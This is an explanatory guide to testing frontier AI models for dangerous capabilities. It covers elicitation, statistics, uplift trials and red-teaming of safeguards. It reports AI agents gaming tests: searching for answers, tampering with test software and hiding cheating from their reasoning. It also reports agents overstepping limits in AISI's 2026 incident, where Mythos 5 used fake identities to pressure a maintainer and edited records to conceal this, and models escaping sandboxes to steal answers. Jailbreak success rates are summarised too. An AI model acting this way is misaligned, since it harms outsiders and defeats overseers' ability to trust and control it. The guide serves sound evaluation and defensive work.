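Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or more time to reason. It can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose two models get the same prompt, and A scores 50% while B scores 40%. The testers then spend a week improving the prompt for each model, and A rises to 55% and B to 65%. The first comparison is right for predicting what happens when people type the same simple request into both models, while the second is better for predicting what a determined gang could do with each.

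The network's guidance resolves part of this tension by asking testers to mark every model's answers in the same way, while allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A tester could still favour a model by working harder on it. A reasonable safeguard would be to give each model the same budget of staff time and computing for elicitation, and to publish the scores from the shared prompt as well.

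The computing budget deserves particular attention because AISI found that raising the usual cap on agents' computing changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. A low cap that interrupts only the newest models, for example, hides part of their improvement.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. The best of the 20 will score about 65% by luck, and reporting that score would make the model look much more capable than it is.

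The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Testers shouldn't look at the final set while tuning.

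These percentages work badly for small benchmarks. A benchmark of 40 tasks would have only about ten left for the final result, and a score of five out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The network acknowledges that the number of tasks usually matters more than the percentage. In that case, it may be better to tune the prompt on similar tasks from another source and keep all 40 for the result.

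### How many runs are enough?

If a model fails every time in 60 runs, its true success rate could still be about 5%. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* (the rule of three), which is 5% for 60 runs.

At a success rate of 5%, an attacker who can try 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Even a rate of 0.2% gives an 86% chance over 1,000 tries.

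| Runs without a success | True rate the result can't rule out | Chance of a success in 20 tries at that rate | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 4% | 86% |

The number of runs needed therefore depends on how often the attacker in the threat model could try, and on the testers' budget. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000.

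These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 60 failures came from 12 tasks with five attempts each, and that the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The repeated attempts then add no information, and the rule of three gives 3/12, or 25%, instead of 5%.

The same problem affects predictions about attackers. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a model has a 5% chance against every target, so repeated attempts would help an attacker. It could also mean that the model always beats one target in 20 and never beats the others, so trying the same target again would be pointless. Testers can distinguish these cases only by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task.

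Comparisons between models need enough data too. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a three-point lead over another model means very little. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. AISI's free tool optstop keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough. Testers should decide in advance how precise the estimates need to be, because stopping when the score looks right would bias it.

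A single success can be more informative than many failures. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that completes a task has conclusively shown the capability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. The success must be genuine for this to hold.

### Finding out why a score is wrong

The network recommends starting with small runs, so that testers find mistakes before they spend most of their budget. They should compare the early results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model is running a compressed or badly configured version. Testers should also keep a complete record of each run, including the model's version and settings. They should read the transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results, because an average score can hide problems that are easy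 to spot there.

A telltale sign of contamination is that a model does much better on questions that were public before its training data ended than on later questions of similar difficulty.

**Unreliable graders.** Testers often use another AI model to mark written answers. They can detect a bad grader by comparing its marks with people's marks on a sample of the same answers. But high overall agreement can be misleading when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader accepts all 20 but also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The grader agrees with a perfect human marker 95% of the time but reports a score of 6.9% instead of 2%. In a case like this, people should check every answer the grader accepts, here only 69.

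**Refusals can look like inability.** The sign of a refusal is a failed transcript in which the model declines, apologises or gives a vague answer instead of making a mistake. If a model answers 42 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30, its score is 42% overall but 60% on the questions it tried. Its true ability could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, so testers should report refusals separately. A keyword search will find obvious refusals, but someone has to read the answers to find subtler ones. The network says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

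**Cheating.** An agent may find the answer without doing the task. The clearest sign is a correct answer with nothing in the transcript that could have produced it. AISI checked five models for cheating, looking at 475 runs of its hacking tests for each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers, and others interfered with the software running the test.

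Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models said less than half the time that their actions were wrong. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, according to an AISI finding quoted by the security news site CyberScoop. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating affected its published results.

A larger study suggests that cheating can seriously distort a benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts it examined, so rates vary a lot with the models, the tasks and how closely people check.

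Dreadnode also tested a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure for cheating. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got a pass by cheating, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own systems. Four models cheated more after a warning, though this may have been chance because each model had only one run per task under each prompt. A clear warning is worth including because it is easy to add, but testers still have to check the transcripts.

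### AISI's July 2026 incident

Cheating mostly threatens the accuracy of a test, but an agent that ignores the limits of its task can also harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across ten of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026).

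In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent files and messages to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

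The agents had been doing this since 25 July. AISI's staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

None of the agents broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which is common in capability tests. Its general security monitoring caught the data transfers, but AISI wasn't monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

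In some runs, an error in the prompt made matters worse by leading the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task's limits. This error would have made the scores unreliable even if nobody outside the test had been affected. But it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

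Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. That estimate is shaky because the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes before resuming them. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring each test as it runs, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It also planned to check that each task can be solved within the rules. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its testing. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting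 incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

### Other tests that reached real systems

AISI's incident was one of several in 2026, and the agents reached the outside world for different reasons:

| Test | Why the agent could reach real systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI allowed internet access | Agents targeted real people and a software project |
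| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Two experimental models got out of the test environment | They broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers |
| Irregular's test of an OpenAI model | A configuration error | The model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target |
| Tests of Claude models by one of Anthropic's partners | A configuration error | Models gained access to other organisations' systems in four incidents |

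The software company SoftwareSeni summarises the Hugging Face case, and another, Hexnode, covers the mistaken attack on the website. Irregular paused its tests after that attack and notified the people affected. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September.

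Stronger containment of the test environment would have helped in the Hugging Face case, but not in AISI's, where the testers had allowed the access themselves. The two configuration errors were a different problem, because testers believed that the agents had no internet access and nobody had checked thoroughly enough. In Anthropic's case, the models were also told, falsely, in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

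Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long such an error can go unnoticed. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious. Anthropic could do this search only because it had kept the transcripts.

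OpenAI responded by moving training and tests of its frontier models into offline environments with several layers of isolation. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it then had its strongest models attack these defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that an environment is offline just because they designed it to be. Paubox, an email security company, reports that OpenAI also planned to review how it decides on requests for internet access in outside tests and when those tests must stop.

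### The ten US practices

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and handling such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices in five stages. (CISA is the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
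| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with the people affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The technical controls address many of the problems in the 2026 incidents. Agents should have only the access they need, and any internet traffic should go through a monitored gateway, ideally to a short list of approved sites. The agents' instructions should state the limits of the task. Testers should use each environment only once where they can and restrict communication between agents, to make it harder for one agent to leave help for the next. They also need a way to stop an agent quickly and should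 expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently.

To prepare for incidents, an organisation should run drills, decide how it will rate severity, and give outsiders a way to report problems. An open-source maintainer, for example, may notice a strange contribution before the testers do.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or controls, even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't. AISI's case clearly meets the definition of an incident. Irregular's is less clear, because the model had instructions to attack something with that name. Testers would still be wise to report such cases, since the website's owner suffers the same attack.

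Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that testers should practise emergency shutdowns and give agents passwords and access keys that expire quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control the risk. The Dreadnode study supports that warning, because some models cheated even under the strictest prompt.

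### Realism and safety

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic. A real attacker can download tools, look up a flaw or read a manual, so an offline test may underestimate how much a model could help an attacker. AISI had a good reason for its original arrangement, but it put outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part at risk, including the software maintainer.

Internet access can also make a test less accurate. If solutions to a puzzle are online, an agent may find them instead of solving it, as some did in AISI's and Dreadnode's tests. For puzzles, an offline test is usually safer and more accurate.

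Deciding whether to allow internet access is harder for a simulated attack on a whole network. Testers can put local copies of common tools and manuals inside the environment, which preserves much of the realism, but an agent might need something they didn't include. They could estimate how much this matters by comparing offline runs with runs through a gateway to a few approved websites. If the scores are similar, there is little reason to allow more access. If scores are much higher with the gateway, the offline result is too low, and testers should say so when they report it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, which seems the better policy.

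An isolated environment may also look artificial, which makes evaluation awareness more likely, and the signs are difficult to hide. In an experiment that AISI described in April, a sandboxed agent identified AISI by name despite countermeasures, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Bad behaviour is not excusable just because a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident with simulated targets. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such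 behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

For the same reason, testers can't rely on the model to act safely. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

By recreating an incident in a simulation, testers can study dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it and repeat the experiment on new models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, Astra had never attacked the security systems around its hacking tasks. The two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, so a tester who ran only OpenAI's would have missed the problem.

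## Measuring how much a model helps people: uplift studies

When a threat model involves a human attacker, such as the science graduate in Anthropic's CB-1, testers can run an uplift study. They recruit people who resemble the attacker, randomly assign them to work with the model or with ordinary tools, and compare the results.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, the ones who were already good with computers would probably choose the model, and researchers could mistake their skill for the model's help. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

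### Designing the experiment

Researchers can't recruit real terrorists, so they use students or professionals instead. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials, the design described above), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several worried about this substitution, because a paid volunteer has different motives from a terrorist and takes different risks. Cost also affects who takes part. One interviewee wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students.

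The comparison group usually gets the internet without AI, which is hard to arrange now that search engines show AI summaries. Giving that group last year's models would be a reasonable alternative, but the study would then measure how much the new model adds to what attackers already have, rather than to the internet alone.

In a study that lasts an afternoon, people have little time to learn how to use the model or recover from a mistake. A two-month study costs far more, and participants drop out, swap tips with the other group or start using AI at home.

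Participants may do a written task, such as producing a plan, or a practical one in a laboratory. For biological weapons, researchers need a stand-in task that requires similar skills without teaching anyone to make something dangerous. Every stand-in omits some part of the real task. If participants work in a laboratory that is already stocked, for example, the study can't measure whether a model would help someone equip one.

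### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

RAND and OpenAI published uplift studies in January 2024. In RAND's study, small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving all of them the internet and half of each group GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of interest for their designs, since the models they tested were much weaker than today's.

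Anthropic found a larger effect when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model.

A plan that earns 2.5 times the marks isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. That depends on what the marks are given for, and a plan can earn most of them but still fail because it omits one essential thing. There were also few participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, give 8 to 10 as typical of earlier uplift studies.

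### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates. (This is the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict.)

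All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, on laptops that blocked AI tools. They could read discussion forums but not post questions. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

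The participants worked on their own for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless and carried a gene for a glowing protein. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

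The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

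### Why four successes against five settle so little

It is tempting to read the main result as evidence that AI gave novices no help. The numbers are too small for that. Suppose *a* of *m* people succeed with the model and *b* of *n* succeed without it. The ratio of the two success rates has an approximate 95% range that runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96*s*) to the ratio multiplied by it, where

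*s* = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1/*m* − 1/*n*)

When few people succeed, 1/*a* and 1/*b* are large, so the range is wide however many people took part. The table applies the formula to two of the trial's results and to an invented one in which ten people with AI completed the central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.83 |
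| Three central tasks (invented) | 10 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.97 | 0.71 to 5.5 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 |

Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got a range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the first row. AI could therefore have done anything from cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Even if twice as many people had succeeded with AI as without it, the range would still have included 1, which means no effect. The range for growing cells is much narrower, even though the participants were the same, because about half or more of each group succeeded.

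The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%. At 156 hours per person, that is about 134,000 hours of laboratory work.

Counting partial progress requires far fewer resources. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people's successes repeatedly. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few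 people had finished, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

Together, the results suggest that the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help. They make a tenfold increase very unlikely, but a doubling remains possible and could matter a lot in a threat model with many attackers.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much clearer effect on tasks that people can do at a desk. Ten people without a science background answered questions from tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience, worked on longer problems, typically one each, either with or without AI. People had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

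Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert virologists' average. Novices with AI also beat the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but not on the test of everyday laboratory methods. On one long virology problem, people without AI did slightly better than those with it (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the paper that explained the method, which left much less searching for a model to do. Poorly chosen materials can hide uplift in this way, and a weak comparison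 group can exaggerate it.

Ten people answered most of the question sets, so the results depend heavily on how those ten used AI, even though each answered many questions. The researchers also alternated their conditions instead of assigning them at random. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on VCT, but they make the exact size of the effect less certain.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. On the test of everyday laboratory methods, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and some evidently rejected good advice. An uplift study can therefore underestimate what a more trusting or more practised user would achieve.

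### Why the laboratory gave a different answer

Both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and versions of Gemini 2.5, so better models don't explain the difference. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it either, because the factor of 3.4 on the computer tasks is above the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.6, though the two figures measure success on very different things.

A more likely reason is that the model can do a written test itself, but a person has to do laboratory work such as growing healthy cells. A novice who copies a correct answer gets full marks, and people in the computer study did better when they deferred more to the AI.

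Novices in the laboratory also had to notice problems and work out what to ask, which the experts who wrote VCT had already done for its questions. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to it. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more photographs, weren't measurably more successful at growing cells, so telling everyone to use it more might not have helped much.

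Finally, a practical project can fail because of one weak stage. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. The main measure required success at all three central tasks, so help with growing cells was of little use to someone who couldn't assemble the DNA. A written test marks each question separately, so a model's strengths still count when it has a serious weakness.

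A tester should therefore match the study to the stage of the threat model suspected of being the obstacle. A written study measures something close to the real task if that stage is planning or design. If it is laboratory work, even a very large effect on written answers is only a reason to run a practical trial.

### A trial with penetration testers

In cybersecurity, participants can do something close to the real task on a computer, which removes much of the gap between written and practical work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled study of penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. The researchers recruited 40 participants, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. The other person could not use any language model.

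The agent was Claude Code, a programming tool, running DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose that model partly because it rarely refused authorised work on safety grounds. This is sensible for measuring ability, but the result applies to an attacker with a similarly compliant model.

Two experts independently rated the severity of 128 findings on a five-level scale, and a third reviewed their disagreements. Grading the findings avoids part of the problem in the laboratory trial, because a participant who gets only partway into a network still provides useful information. Matching helps when there are only 20 people in each group, since one unusually skilled person could otherwise shift the average.

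The study also shows why testers can't infer uplift from how well a model performs without human help. The agent failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the network on its own. A test of autonomy would have recorded a failure at that stage, but a person who can gain the foothold might still save a lot of time by using the agent for everything else.

### Models that change before the results arrive

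Two of the models in the laboratory trial had not been released when it began. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, the week the trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models, and can't show how much any one of them contributed.

Developers can also change a model without announcing it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests, although its name was the same. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it no longer measures the effect of a single version. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison becomes unreliable. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available throughout a study.

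The results of uplift studies can still go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The main obstacle for novices, assembling DNA, may also have changed, because models now do well on tests of designing DNA fragments. The trial's result is therefore an especially uncertain guide to how much current models help at that stage.

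Repeating a trial is much harder than rerunning a benchmark because it requires recruiting new people. Comparing a new AI group with the old comparison group would save money, but the new recruits would probably be more used to AI than the old group was. One interviewee pointed out that familiarity with AI matters for safety decisions, which often depend on how well people will use a model after years of practice, while a trial measures how well they use it now.

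An eight-week trial takes longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as enough for most outside evaluations, and some testers get only a few days. Developers can run a short written study before release and use laboratory trials every year or so to check whether the written results still predict practical success. Interviewees also suggested studying phased releases, in which some customers get a model before others for reasons unrelated to their skill. This could cheaply measure how much a model helps with ordinary uses, but the results would come too late to decide whether to release a dangerous model at all.

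### Cheating, expectations and missing details

People in the comparison group aren't supposed to use AI, but they may be tempted to because it is free and on most phones. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 admitted to using it occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Some practitioners let participants admit to this at the end of a study without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude their results. Performance bonuses make volunteers try harder, as a real attacker would, but also give them a reason to cheat.

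Participants also know whether they have AI, and those who do may be more confident or persistent as a result. Researchers can hide the groups only from the people marking the work. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the study is meant to measure, because a real attacker would also know they had AI, and their extra persistence could be part of the danger.

Readers of a system card often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Of the interviewees' complaints, this one about published results would be the easiest to fix, because disclosing how many people took part, what the comparison group could use and how long everyone had usually wouldn't help an attacker. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

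Practitioners also want common tasks and shared conventions for comparison groups, so that a result of "twice as good" means roughly the same thing in two studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of US guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

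## Red-teaming a model's safeguards

Participants in the laboratory trial used models without the usual filters. Most real attackers would face those filters, so the risk from a release also depends on how hard the safeguards are to get past, which red-teamers test by attacking them.

A benchmark can measure safeguards too, but it uses a fixed list of requests and reports an average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor screening the model's conversations caught 80.6% of the cases in a deliberately difficult cybersecurity set. But attackers won't send a representative sample of requests. Anyone who finds a way of asking that the monitor misses can use it repeatedly, and the monitor then offers little protection, despite its average.

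Red-teamers also change their approach when something fails, which can greatly alter the result. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks that continued over several. Against GPT-5.4, the success rate was 2.74% for single-message attacks and 24.68% for the longer ones. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models tested, sometimes because the longer attacks did worse, so a tester can't work out one rate from the other.

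### Deciding what counts as a breach

For severe harms, testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one, because getting reliable help with a weapon is very different from getting a model to say something offensive once. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal varies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of them wouldn't count, even though it would be very useful to an attacker.

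Testers also need a rule for judging each answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters, the grader compares each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would contain, and counts it as a breach if it covers at least a set number of them. This excludes answers that sound alarming but contain nothing useful.

Without an agreed rule, people can argue indefinitely about what counts as a breach. In 2026, SecurityWeek reported on a researcher's disputed claim to have bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that getting past the model's own refusals didn't disable the separate safeguards around it. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim against its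 own product. Red-teamers should also record which model answered, because Anthropic says Fable 5's filters can pass a cybersecurity request to the older Opus 4.8.

The line is particularly hard to draw in cybersecurity. SecurityBrief UK lists Anthropic's four categories for Fable 5: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The safeguards should block the first two. But Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk dual use includes the daily work of security professionals, and that the difference between legitimate use and misuse depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission. A red-teamer who gets help with an ordinary penetration test has breached the policy but may not have shown any danger.

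Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI suggest a partial solution in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). They score what the user asked for separately from what the model provided, and use both scores to judge how serious a finding is. This distinguishes a vague answer to a seriously harmful request from a working tool obtained through an innocent-looking request. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

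### Attack, fix and attack again

Once testers have defined a breach, they work through a cycle:

1. Choose the attackers, and set their budget of time, money and attempts.
2. Decide how much of the safeguards they can see.
3. Record every attempt, including the failures.
4. Grade each breach by what it would let an attacker do.
5. Reproduce the breach and fix it.
6. Attack again with the old breach, variations on it and new ideas.

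As part of OpenAI's preparations for GPT-5.6, four private firms attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges conversations and immediately see how the filters had labelled each attempt. This extra visibility partly makes up for testers having only weeks, while attackers have as long as the product is on sale.

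AISI's testers have had even deeper access. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models, and switched off parts of the protection on request. This helps testers learn which layer stopped an attack. If one filter stops every attack, a flaw in it would be serious.

When OpenAI grades a breach of a model's safeguards, it checks whether the model is still capable after the jailbreak, because some jailbreaks impair the model so much that its help is useless. The best jailbreak from the company's automated search barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks on the CyberGym benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks. That fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

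That zero applies to one jailbreak. AISI attacked the same safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making fixes in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks on them. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

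GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than the previous model. According to OpenAI, old cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying attacks on ExploitBench, and four private firms found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who had more information than the firms, including the company's internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks. OpenAI added protections against them. Some of the improvement may be due to a harder test. OpenAI says the firms got feedback on what the filters blocked, but it doesn't mention access to the monitor's reasoning, which testers could read for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also lists no jailbreak testing by AISI, which had kept succeeding against the previous model.

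A retest should include harmless requests, because developers can always stop more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind. In SecureBio's test of biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the requests that still get through are and how many biologists need the model for their work.

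### Experts, competitions and automated attacks

Developers can hire specialists, offer prizes to the public or use software to generate attacks. Large testing programmes usually combine these methods, because each misses weaknesses that the others find.

| Attackers | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Days or weeks of scarce people's time | Deep in a few subjects, including whether an answer would work | Low, since much depends on who takes part |
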